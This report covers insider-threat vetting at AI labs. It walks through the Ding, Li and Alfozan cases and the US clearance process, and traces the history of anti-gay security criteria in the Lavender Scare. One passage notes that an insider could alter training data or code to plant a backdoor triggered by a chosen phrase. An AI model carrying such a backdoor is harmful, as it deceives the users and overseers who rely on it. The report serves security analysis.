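# Security vetting of AI lab staff and the history of prejudiced clearance criteria

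## What an insider at an AI lab could take, and how people are cleared

Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct before or during their access to something sensitive. Governments vet diplomats, soldiers and weapons scientists. In the United States, formal vetting ends in a security clearance, a government decision that someone may receive classified information. The most capable AI systems are built by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and a few other companies, known in the field as labs. These labs now hold files that foreign states would like to have, and governments are pressing them to vet their staff more closely.

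Officials who decide whom to trust have a mixed record. In the 1950s the US government forced out thousands of gay and lesbian employees as security risks, largely on the theory that blackmailers could get at them. Historians call this the Lavender Scare. A lab that writes vetting criteria today faces the same problem those officials handled so badly, which is to tell the grounds that predict betrayal from the grounds that merely sound as if they should. It helps to begin with what there is to betray. (An "insider" here is anyone with authorized access to an organization's premises, systems or secrets who could misuse it. Most insiders never do.)

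### What there is to take

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A training program gradually adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

Most of what a lab spends on a model goes into producing that set of files. RAND (2024), the US policy research organization, cited estimates of thousands of GPU-years for OpenAI's GPT-4 (one GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model would need that computing power, the training data, and the developer's many improvements in method. A thief with the files would need little more than the money to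 run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per 750 words or so, and the architecture, meaning the design that the numbers fit into. An attacker may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A stolen copy also comes without its developer's controls. A lab can train a model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. It can do none of the watching or closing on somebody else's machines, and it cannot recall the file. (Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are a different matter. RAND leaves them out, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.)

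The size of a leading model's weights makes their theft easier to detect. The weights take up terabytes, and sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. Few employees need direct access to the full weights, and most can work through an interface that returns the model's outputs without letting them copy the weights.

A lab's other secrets have neither advantage. The architecture is a small piece of information, and RAND points out that it can leave over a network or "in the mind of an engineer". Many more people need to know it, because researchers cannot improve a design they are not allowed to see. The same goes for training methods, including which data to use and in what order, which experiments failed, and how to keep thousands of chips busy at once. A rival who learns these things still has to pay for a training run, but wastes less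 money on it. A lab's secrets also include what it plans to release, what it has told the government, and how far ahead it thinks it is.

An insider can also do damage without taking anything. Someone who can alter training data or training code could make a model worse or plant a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when a chosen phrase or situation triggers it. RAND called the integrity of models important but left it outside the scope of its study. This risk matters for vetting because some people who can change a model can't copy it.

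RAND's study also introduced the scale that most discussions of lab security now use. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a lab at that level could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attacks. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and Level 5 (SL5) should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale names insiders at Level 3, but they remain a threat at higher levels, because a state that cannot break in over the network can try to hire, bribe or frighten someone already inside. A lab aiming for SL5 therefore has to worry about its staff more than a lab aiming for Level 3 does.

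### Planted, recruited, alone

People who betray an employer arrive at it by different routes, and a check before hiring works very differently on each.

A planted insider takes the job in order to steal. Pre-hire checks are most likely to catch this kind of insider because there is already something to find, such as a false name, an invented degree, a listed employer who has never heard of the applicant, or an undeclared tie to a foreign intelligence service. But they can still miss one, since a competent intelligence service would pick someone with a real degree and a clean record.

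A recruited insider joins in good faith and turns later, after somebody offers money, a better job or a cause, or makes a threat. This person has done nothing wrong at the time of the check, so an investigator can find only circumstances that might make the person easier to recruit later, such as heavy debts or parents within reach of a hostile government. Acting on these circumstances means predicting what an innocent person will do, and most of the trouble in the history of clearances comes from such predictions.

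A lone insider has no handler and acts out of a grievance, for profit, or to please a new employer. Investigators have no suspicious contacts to discover because nobody else is involved, so a check helps only if the person has done something similar before and it left a record.

Pre-hire checks catch planted insiders with poor cover and the occasional applicant with a record of theft or fraud. They cannot detect anything that starts after the hiring date. In the best-documented AI case, all the relevant conduct began after hiring.

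### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centers where the company trains large models. In spring 2022 he started copying internal documents. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, he put text from them into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. By the government's count, he moved 1,255 documents, totaling some 14,000 pages, over about a year.

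The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). They did not include weights. At 3,000 characters a page, the plain text of 14,000 pages comes to about 42 megabytes. The connection that takes four and a half hours to transfer two terabytes of weights would transfer that text in under a second.

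Prosecutors said that while Ding still worked at Google, he became involved with a Chinese company, Rongshu, which offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and he applied to a talent program that the Chinese government sponsors.

Google caught him itself, but late. According to the original indictment of March 2024, the company noticed an upload from China in early December 2023 and questioned him, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. Google learned only at the end of that month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, some more than a year and a half old.

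A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, and on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on those seven counts for lack of evidence. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found the theft counts well supported. The espionage evidence fell short partly because the uploads behind the charges ended in the spring of 2023, while the government's evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Chhabria also wrote, in the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with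 the government".

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The sentence also includes a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) noted in October, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

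A background check in 2019 would have shown the engineer's nationality, education and past jobs. It could not have found the copying or the Chinese company's efforts to recruit him, because both began three years later. A rule against hiring Chinese nationals would have kept him out, along with every other Chinese engineer at Google. A rule that employees must declare outside jobs and companies would have required him to disclose his or lie about them in 2022 and 2023, and Google could have checked his answers.

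### Xuechen Li at xAI

The case of Xuechen Li involves no foreign state. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. In a lawsuit filed on August 28, 2025, xAI alleged that he uploaded proprietary data to personal storage on July 25 and resigned three days later to take a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that xAI also alleged he had just sold about $7 million of employee stock and that, when confronted, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to conceal it.

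These are a plaintiff's allegations, made when the two companies were already suing each other. xAI later sued OpenAI separately and lost again in 2026 after amending its complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes Judge Lin's view that xAI had tried to make "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking a candidate about past projects, look like attempts to arrange a theft.

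How xAI first noticed the upload is less clear than what followed, but the confrontation came after the data had allegedly been taken. A background check in early 2024 would have turned up an accomplished AI researcher. If xAI's account is right, Li is a lone insider of the most ordinary commercial kind, an employee who takes his work to a competitor. A search for foreign ties has no bearing on that risk, but limits on what one engineer can access might have reduced it.

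### The recorder at OpenAI

In the most recent and least settled case, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026. It was plugged into a USB port behind the television and hidden with toilet paper. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had put it there about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

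The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, on October 9, and the company fired him the same day. Much of the evidence in the complaint concerns his movements. ABC News reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that the room had no camera when the device was placed there, but other cameras showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, and the FBI says it filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television on October 5. He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that OpenAI had supposedly restricted his access to parts of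 the office by then. The company told her that it had coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI.

Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings, and OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

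Prosecutors and the defense have so far argued over Alfozan's alleged foreign connection in bail hearings. According to WIRED, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), prosecutors alleged that during 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to come home for a job on a new AI project. They also said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the first was canceled. The defense answered that the man who booked the second flight is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier ordered Alfozan held, ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond with an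 ankle monitor. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

If OpenAI had commissioned a thorough commercial check in the summer of 2025, the check would have found degrees from MIT and Berkeley, five years at Meta and a Saudi passport. The alleged messages might have already begun, since prosecutors date them from 2025, but commercial screening firms don't read applicants' WhatsApp messages. Even the messages would have been hard to interpret, because a Gulf royal who tries to hire an MIT-trained engineer for a national AI program could simply be recruiting. The arrest still set off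 a dispute over whether labs should hire foreign nationals, which this report covers with the evidence on nationality.

Three cases are too few to generalize from, and they are not a fair sample because they include only those that a company noticed and then took to the authorities or to court. A planted insider with good cover who copied a file and resigned politely would not be among them. Still, Ding stole documents and Alfozan is accused of recording conversations, so tight control over the weights alone would not have prevented the theft or the alleged recording.

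### How a US clearance works

People who want labs to vet their staff more seriously are often thinking of the government's clearance system, which goes well beyond a check before hiring.

A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor the government has approved for classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires one. Candidates must generally be US citizens, though agencies can, and rarely do, grant non-citizens limited access for special expertise. The citizenship rule would have excluded Ding and Alfozan regardless of their conduct.

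The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire. For decades this has been Standard Form 86, though the government has approved a successor called the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Form 86 covers homes, jobs, relatives, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and foreign contacts, with most questions reaching back seven or ten years. One of the more specific questions is whether any foreign national has offered the candidate a job in the past seven years, which is close to what prosecutors allege about Alfozan and the Saudi royal. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime that the government can prosecute separately from any other offense.

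The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then investigates the candidate on behalf of most agencies. Investigators take fingerprints and pull police, court, credit and government records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the candidate, former colleagues, neighbors and other people who know the candidate. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph. The investigators collect information but do not decide whether to grant the clearance.

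An adjudicator makes the decision by weighing the file under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect on June 8, 2017. This report uses the 2017 version of the directive's 13 guidelines, so an applicant would need to check for later amendments.

| Guideline | What adjudicators look for |
| --- | --- |
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Involvement in or support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or violent overthrow |
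| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts, property or money abroad that could create pressure or a conflict of interest |
| C. Foreign preference | Acts that put another country's interests first |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that is criminal, shows poor judgment or opens the person to coercion |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, above all lies during the vetting itself |
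| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, problem gambling |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgment or reliability |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, or misuse of legal ones |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability (seeking counseling does not count against anyone) |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses, whether or not a prosecutor brought charges |
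| K. Handling protected information | Past leaks or carelessness with secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Work or service, especially for foreign interests, that conflicts with the job |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized access, copying or tampering |

Each guideline lists conditions that count against a candidate and others that reduce the concern. Debts are a concern under guideline F, for instance, but much less of one if they came from an illness and the candidate is paying them off. Under the whole-person rule, the adjudicator must also consider the candidate's life as a whole, good and bad, and weigh nine factors: how serious the conduct was, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, their motive, the potential for coercion, and how likely a repetition is. Adjudicators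 don't calculate a score, and two careful ones can judge the same file differently.

When doubt remains, SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve it in favor of national security, which in practice means against the candidate. This is roughly the reverse of a criminal trial. Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage because the government had not proved a link to the Chinese state beyond a reasonable doubt. An adjudicator with the same evidence about Rongshu, Zhisuan and the talent program could have refused him a clearance without much hesitation and without having to decide whom he was working for.

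Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. The government has been replacing that cycle with continuous vetting, which runs automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records for as long as the person has access. Cleared people must also report certain foreign contacts, foreign travel and outside work. Continuous vetting and reporting are the only parts of the process that can catch someone who becomes a threat after being hired, and their reach is limited. The records show an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they may not show a company founded quietly in China, and they won't show an employee uploading a PDF to a personal cloud account. An employer has to monitor its own network to detect the upload.

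A private employer's background check covers much less than a clearance investigation. The company, usually through a screening firm and with the applicant's written consent, confirms identity, degrees and past jobs, searches court records for convictions, and for some posts checks credit. It cannot search intelligence files or send federal agents to talk to the neighbors, and an applicant who lies to it about foreign contacts usually risks only the job. The check generally happens once. The employer also has no equivalent of SEAD 4 unless it writes its own, so the same finding may disqualify an applicant at one company and not at another. Labs that want something in between, with deeper checks for the few people who can access the weights, have to choose which of SEAD 4's 13 guidelines to borrow, and some of those have a worse history than others.

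## How gay employees came to be treated as security risks

Of the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4, the one on sexual behavior has the worst history. From the late 1940s until 1975, the US government dismissed civilian employees because they were gay or suspected of being gay. Officials called these people security risks, mostly without accusing them of siding with an enemy. The label let officials dismiss people whom no one could have shown to be disloyal.

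### Loyalty, suitability and security risk

A government can ask separately whether an employee is disloyal, unsuitable or a security risk. A disloyal employee sides with an enemy, like a clerk who carries documents to the Soviet embassy out of conviction. An unsuitable employee is unfit for the job, like a clerk who arrives drunk every morning, even if the office handles no secrets. A security risk is someone who might give up secrets without meaning any harm, like a clerk who loves the country and does good work but talks too freely after drinking.

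An official needs different evidence to dismiss someone as disloyal, unsuitable or a security risk. Disloyalty concerns what the person wants now, so the official has to find acts, memberships or statements that reveal it, and the employee can answer them. Unsuitability rests on conduct, and the employee can ask what the conduct has to do with the work. To call someone a security risk, the official needs only a trait and a plausible story about how an enemy might use it, even if nothing has happened yet. The employee can hardly disprove a story about the future, and a spotless record doesn't help much, because even a loyal person can be considered a security risk.

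In the late 1940s different bodies handled questions of loyalty, suitability and security. The boards President Truman set up in 1947 could judge only the loyalty of federal employees. Suitability belonged to the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw most federal hiring and whose rules had long allowed dismissal for "immoral or notoriously disgraceful conduct". Security risk was the newest and most loosely defined category. When members of Congress asked for an example, officials usually cited drunks or gossips. But the historian David K. Johnson (2004) points out in *The Lavender Scare* that drinking and talking disqualified people only in excess, while a single homosexual encounter was enough. A State Department security officer told Congress in 1951 that he knew of nobody the department had dismissed as a security risk for alcoholism, explaining that it had received no real complaints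 worth investigating.

### The State Department's 91

The practice of treating gay employees as security risks developed at the State Department. In June 1947 the Senate Appropriations Committee warned Secretary of State George Marshall that his department was protecting Communists and employing "admitted homosexuals" in highly classified jobs. The McCarran rider, a clause the committee attached to the department's funding, let the secretary dismiss any employee at his "absolute discretion" in the interest of national security.

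Marshall's new Personnel Security Board wrote two sets of grounds for exclusion, the first covering spies, Communists and their associates. The second covered habitual drunkenness, "sexual perversion", financial irresponsibility and a criminal record, on the theory that a person with such a weakness might start associating with subversives. By Johnson's count, the department's checks caught 31 gay employees in 1947, 28 in 1948 and 31 in 1949. Few people outside the department and Congress paid attention.

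In February 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that 205 Communists worked at the State Department. He later changed the number to 57, and then to 81 "loyalty risks". The department denied employing any Communists but admitted that it had got rid of 202 security risks. On February 28, Senator Styles Bridges asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson what a security risk was. Acheson said the term included people with a defect of character that might lead them into trouble, and he conceded that homosexuality counted as one. His deputy under secretary, John Peurifoy, then mentioned 91 cases in a "shady category". When the chairman told him to be clearer, Peurifoy said that most of them were homosexuals.

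Peurifoy wanted to show that the people his department had forced out were not Communists. Bridges wanted the number, 91, on the record, and had good reason to expect it because Peurifoy had given House members nearly the same testimony behind closed doors a month earlier. Bridges later told an audience in Wisconsin that even he would find it difficult to prove there was one card-carrying Communist in the department. But he said drunkards, criminals and homosexuals were bad security risks too, and the 91 didn't look good. His party could therefore attack the department over security risks without proving disloyalty. The attack worked. In an early sample of the 25,000 letters McCarthy received, only a quarter of the writers were worried about Communist infiltration, and the rest were upset about sex.

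The department rarely used formal security dismissals. Acheson testified that it had removed only one person under the McCarran rider. Most of the 91 had resigned for "personal reasons", and the department kept the real reason in confidential files. Twenty-three of them found other government jobs. After the Senate took an interest, their new agencies removed 22 of them and kept one after reconsidering the facts.

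### The Hoey inquiry

Two senators, Kenneth Wherry and Lister Hill, looked into the matter that spring. Lieutenant Roy Blick, head of the Washington vice squad, told them that 5,000 homosexuals lived in the city and that about 3,700 of them worked for the government. Judith Adkins, an archivist at the National Archives, calls these figures highly speculative in *These People Are Frightened to Death* (2016). Newspapers repeated the numbers widely, and in June the Senate ordered a full investigation.

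The job went to a subcommittee under Senator Clyde Hoey. McCarthy was a member but stepped aside. The subcommittee's staff planned to build a central index of suspected homosexuals, but gave that up because Truman had closed personnel files to Congress. Instead, they sent questionnaires to the armed services and 53 civilian agencies, and consulted close to two dozen doctors. Over five days of closed hearings, the senators heard from intelligence officers, police, judges and psychiatrists, but not from any gay man or lesbian.

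Most agencies told the staff that they wanted no gay employees, but the evidence was mixed. Howard Colvin, acting director of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, wrote that a gay person could lead a normal, well-adjusted life and was not necessarily a bad security risk, and that agencies should decide each case on its merits. This is roughly the whole-person rule that adjudicators apply now. George Raines, a professor of psychiatry at Georgetown University, said he had known a thousand well-adjusted gay men and lesbians, and that psychiatrists got a skewed picture because "only sick people go to a doctor". Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked the surgeon general whether a quick test, like an X-ray, could identify gay people, and he told her that unfortunately there was none.

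Francis Flanagan, the subcommittee's chief counsel, left nearly all of this out when he drafted the final report, the U.S. Senate's *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950). The subcommittee argued for excluding gay people from government because they were generally unsuitable and because they were security risks. To support the claim of unsuitability, it cited the criminal law, a supposed lack of emotional stability, and the alleged danger that gay employees would corrupt younger colleagues and hire one another. To support the claim that they were security risks, it cited emotional instability again, along with blackmail. It relied mainly on the opinions of the FBI, the CIA and military intelligence for its conclusion about security. All of them agreed with that conclusion, but Johnson found no gay American who had been blackmailed into revealing state secrets.

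When employees insisted that they would never give in to a blackmailer, the subcommittee observed that they were worried about friends and colleagues finding out they were gay, and it counted that worry against them.

Hoey's subcommittee did notice that gay employees could have weaker appeal rights than employees accused of disloyalty. In 1950, an employee whom a loyalty board judged disloyal could appeal to a national Loyalty Review Board, which could reexamine the whole case. A gay employee without veterans' preference or civil-service status could not appeal outside the agency. The subcommittee recommended that the government consider an outside board of review. It also wanted officials to resolve any doubts "on the side of caution", an approach SEAD 4 still follows.

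### "Sexual perversion" in Executive Order 10450

Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952 with the slogan "Let's Clean House", and in April 1953 he extended a system like the State Department's to the whole government. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required the head of every agency to make sure that each civilian's employment was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

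Section 8 of the order lists what investigators should look for. It groups "sexual perversion" with drug addiction, habitual drunkenness and disgraceful conduct, and lists facts suggesting that somebody could put pressure on the employee as a separate item. Blackmail was the main public justification for excluding gay employees, but an investigator who had found "sexual perversion" did not also have to find a blackmailer, a secret the employee wanted to protect, or any sign that the employee would give in.

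The same list also included sabotage, treason and membership in subversive groups, so loyalty, suitability and security risk were now all judged by one standard. Eisenhower also revoked Truman's loyalty order and stopped the Loyalty Review Board from accepting new cases. Hoey's subcommittee had wanted to give gay employees something like the appeal that suspected Communists had. Eisenhower instead took that appeal away from suspected Communists, which left the two groups on a more equal footing.

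An agency head could now suspend an employee at once and dismiss them after whatever investigation and review the agency head thought necessary. No other agency could then hire that person until the Civil Service Commission approved. The order's text covers civilian employment in general, including jobs with no access to secrets, although *A History of LGBT Officers & the Central Intelligence Agency* (Ballard, Curlee and Johannessen, 2026) describes it as a rule about clearances. The reasoning for including such jobs had come up in the Hoey hearings, where Senator Karl Mundt worried that a gay janitor might bring in a friend who would one day run the division. Eisenhower told investigators to weigh items such as "sexual perversion" according to how closely a job touched national security, which left agencies some discretion, but Adkins concludes that the effect was still a ban.

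The labels were already interchangeable in practice. According to historians at the NSA (2018), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, four senior staff members there suggested in November 1952 that investigators ask about very indiscreet heterosexual behavior, because it could be as great a security risk as the conduct the agency was already looking for. The security chief, Colonel Leslie Wyman, refused. "Liability to blackmail is not what constitutes the security risk here," he wrote. He argued that the risk came from gay people's weak character and the company they kept, while heterosexual promiscuity was merely unconventional. He added that his office removed gay employees on grounds of suitability, not security. A year later, someone at the agency crossed out the heading "perversion" in the monthly security statistics and wrote in "subversion".

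### How investigators made a case

Most cases began with the police. In 1947 the US Park Police started a "Sex Perversion Elimination Program" in Washington's parks, aimed at gay men. Police usually charged the men they caught there or elsewhere in the city with disorderly conduct, and the men could forfeit $25 and go home without seeing a judge. The arrest stayed on file even though no court had ruled on the charge. In roughly the three years before April 1950, the city and park police made 1,209 such arrests, and 457 of the people arrested said they worked for the government. When the Civil Service Commission finally got the files, it found that 198 of them still worked there.

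From then on the FBI passed arrest records to the Commission, which passed them to the employing agency. In May 1950 the FBI asked police departments nationwide to note federal employment on fingerprint cards, so that, as Adkins puts it, an arrest in California could end a career in Washington. Hoey's staff also passed names to agencies. One investigator, James Thomas, interviewed officials at the General Accounting Office about ten cases, then found two more in the subcommittee's police files that the office didn't know about and sent it the employees' names.

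Informers supplied other names, some in anonymous letters to Hoey's staff. During the 1950s the FBI also watched gay bars and infiltrated two of the first gay and lesbian organizations, according to OutHistory's *FBI and Homosexuality*. Investigators did not need proof of a sexual act, and in the typical case Johnson describes, the evidence was circumstantial. The man had associated with "known homosexuals", or police had arrested him in a known gay meeting place.

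Interrogators then interviewed the employee in a small private room. The standard opening was to tell him that the Commission had received information that he was a homosexual, and to invite his comment. Nearly everyone resigned at this point to avoid publicity. Interrogators also wanted the names of friends and partners, and each name could start a new case. Ballard and colleagues report that when the CIA introduced routine polygraph tests in 1948, it included questions about homosexual activity to find employees to remove.

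Investigators who worked this way kept finding the same kind of people. Only two of the State Department's 91 were women, although women held about 40 percent of federal jobs. Johnson argues that this was because police patrolled places where men met men, and the men they arrested mostly knew other men. A security office looking only at its own files could easily have concluded that the problem was almost entirely male.

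The NSA could point to one success. In October 1954 the FBI arrested Joseph Petersen, who had worked in cryptology for 13 years, for passing classified documents to Dutch associates. Petersen's name had first come up in a Navy investigation of homosexuality. NSA officials never agreed on why he did it, but the agency's security chief expected the administration to use the case to justify Eisenhower's order. In a talk drafted for police officers in 1955, the security chief admitted that asking employees about their partners led down "an awful lot of blind alleys", but argued that the questions had led to Petersen and that there must be others. This is a weak argument, because investigators who search enough private lives will sometimes find a spy, whichever private fact they start from, and Wyman had turned down the proposal to investigate heterosexual employees as closely.

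### How many people lost their jobs

The most reliable count, also the smallest, comes from Hoey's staff, who used agency records to find 574 civilian cases between January 1947 and October 1950. Agencies dismissed 207 of these people, 213 resigned, 85 cleared themselves, and 69 cases were still open. So 420 people had left more than two years before Eisenhower's order. Agencies handled about five cases a month before April 1950 and about 55 a month afterward, when the Senate was scrutinizing them.

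Those 420 do not include most civilians who worked for the armed services, because searching their records would have cost too much. They also leave out the roughly 1,700 applicants whom the Civil Service Commission had turned away by August 1950, a number that rests on a spot check of its files. The military removed another 4,380 people over the same period. Adding the military and civilian cases gives 4,954, a total that is easy to confuse with the 5,000 that historians often give for civilian job losses over the whole purge. They are different numbers. (Johnson's figure of nearly 600 civilian dismissals by November 1950 may simply be the 574 cases, which include people whom agencies cleared.)

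Officials' boasts are an unreliable guide to how many gay employees were fired. In 1950, State Department security officers claimed to be firing one a day, but the department's own count for Congress, as reported by Time magazine, was 54 cases that year and 148 dismissals since 1947.

Only estimates exist for the purge as a whole. Johnson's book, as quoted by Gay Book Reviews, says that "as many as five thousand" people may have lost federal jobs early in the Cold War, and calls the total number affected "incalculable". In an interview, University of Chicago Press' *The Lavender Scare*, he said that partial statistics establish at least several thousand, and that the true number is probably much higher because most people resigned before anyone recorded a reason. He said thousands more lost jobs with private contractors, which generally fired employees whom the government denied a clearance.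 Adkins reports that historians' estimates range from 5,000 to tens of thousands. The ACLU's *Lavender Scare* gives 5,000 to 10,000 without showing how that range was calculated. "Several thousand" seems safe, but the higher figures depend on assumptions about how many people resigned without a recorded reason.

### Kameny, *Norton v. Macy* and the end of the civil service ban

According to Johnson, no fired gay employee openly challenged his dismissal until 1957. That year, the Army Map Service fired Franklin Kameny, an astronomer, because police in California had arrested him a year earlier for consensual contact with another man. Kameny appealed to the Supreme Court, failed there in 1961, and then co-founded the Mattachine Society of Washington to fight the policy. DocsTeach's *Kameny v. Brucker* recounts that he took the protest to the Commission, the Pentagon and the White House in 1965.

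The Commission's chairman, John Macy, defended the ban in a 1966 letter to the society. The considerations he listed included "the revulsion of other employees by homosexual conduct" (quoted in Mattachine Society of Washington, DC, 2020). Because this was an argument about suitability, an employee could always ask what the conduct had to do with the work.

Judges had begun to ask for better reasons for barring applicants. The Commission had barred an applicant named Scott for "immoral conduct" because of a 1947 arrest for loitering, a 1951 arrest "for investigation", and information it did not disclose to him. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for him in 1965 and again in 1968 (D.C. Circuit, 1968).

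The decisive case came from the same court. Early one morning in October 1963, two morals squad officers saw Clifford Norton, a budget analyst at NASA, pick up a man near Lafayette Square, drive him once around it and drop him off. They chased Norton's car, arrested both men and questioned them for two hours about their sexual histories. Officially, the officers were preparing a traffic ticket. The head of the squad telephoned NASA's security chief, who arrived at three in the morning and listened in without identifying himself. He then took Norton to a deserted NASA office, where he and a colleague interrogated him until after six. NASA fired Norton for immoral conduct.

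Because Norton was a veteran, the law allowed the government to dismiss him only for a cause that would "promote the efficiency of the service". In *Norton v. Macy* (1969), Chief Judge David Bazelon accepted that Norton had probably made an advance to the other man, and asked what that had to do with his job. The NASA official who fired him had testified that Norton's work was "very good", that security worries were not enough to influence the decision, and that he had asked personnel officers whether he could avoid dismissing Norton. They told him that firing people for this was the agency's custom. The only remaining reason for the dismissal was that a future incident might embarrass NASA.

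Bazelon ruled that this was not enough. An agency had to show a "reasonably foreseeable, specific connection" between the conduct and the efficiency of the service. He gave unpaid debts as an example of conduct with a traceable effect on the government's work. Creditors could seize part of other workers' wages but not a federal employee's, so they pestered the agency, and if enough employees defaulted, shops might stop giving federal workers credit. Even then, Bazelon noted, the Commission expected agencies to consider the debtor's good faith and to dismiss only the hopeless cases.

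The ruling was narrower than later accounts sometimes suggest, because it restricted the suitability argument but left the security-risk argument largely alone. Bazelon said that homosexual conduct might still justify dismissal in some cases, and that the potential for blackmail could be relevant where classified information was at stake. His colleague Edward Tamm dissented, arguing that gay employees remained targets for "public reproach and private extortion" and that judges should leave such decisions to agencies.

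In 1972 a lawyer for a federal employee named Singer pointed out that Singer's supervisor and co-workers had no complaint about his performance or conduct. *Singer v. United States Civil Service Commission* records that the Commission's examiner considered this and ordered his removal anyway. The Commission did not change its rules until 1975, after more lawsuits and protests, when it barred agencies from rejecting or dismissing people for being gay. The change covered civil-service employment but not security clearances, and officials continued for two more decades to hold homosexuality against people who needed a clearance.

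### Britain and Canada

Britain also excluded gay employees, but with less publicity. In *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present*, Katherina Gonzales (2026) reviews a history by Daniel Lomas, who finds that the government announced a political purge procedure in March 1948, when secret screening was already under way. After two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, defected to Moscow in 1951, officials introduced "positive vetting", a more intrusive check that covered both politics and "character defects", including money troubles, drink and homosexuality. Lomas rejects the idea of a British McCarthyism, but he also rejects an older account in which only 25 civil servants had lost their jobs through vetting by the early 1980s. In 1967 alone, officials ran 233,000 names through a simpler covert check against police and MI5 files, and turned down 2,373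 serving officials and 3,790 applicants. Those refusals were for all reasons, so we can't tell from them how many gay people Britain excluded. Britain barred gay staff from the most sensitive posts until 1991.

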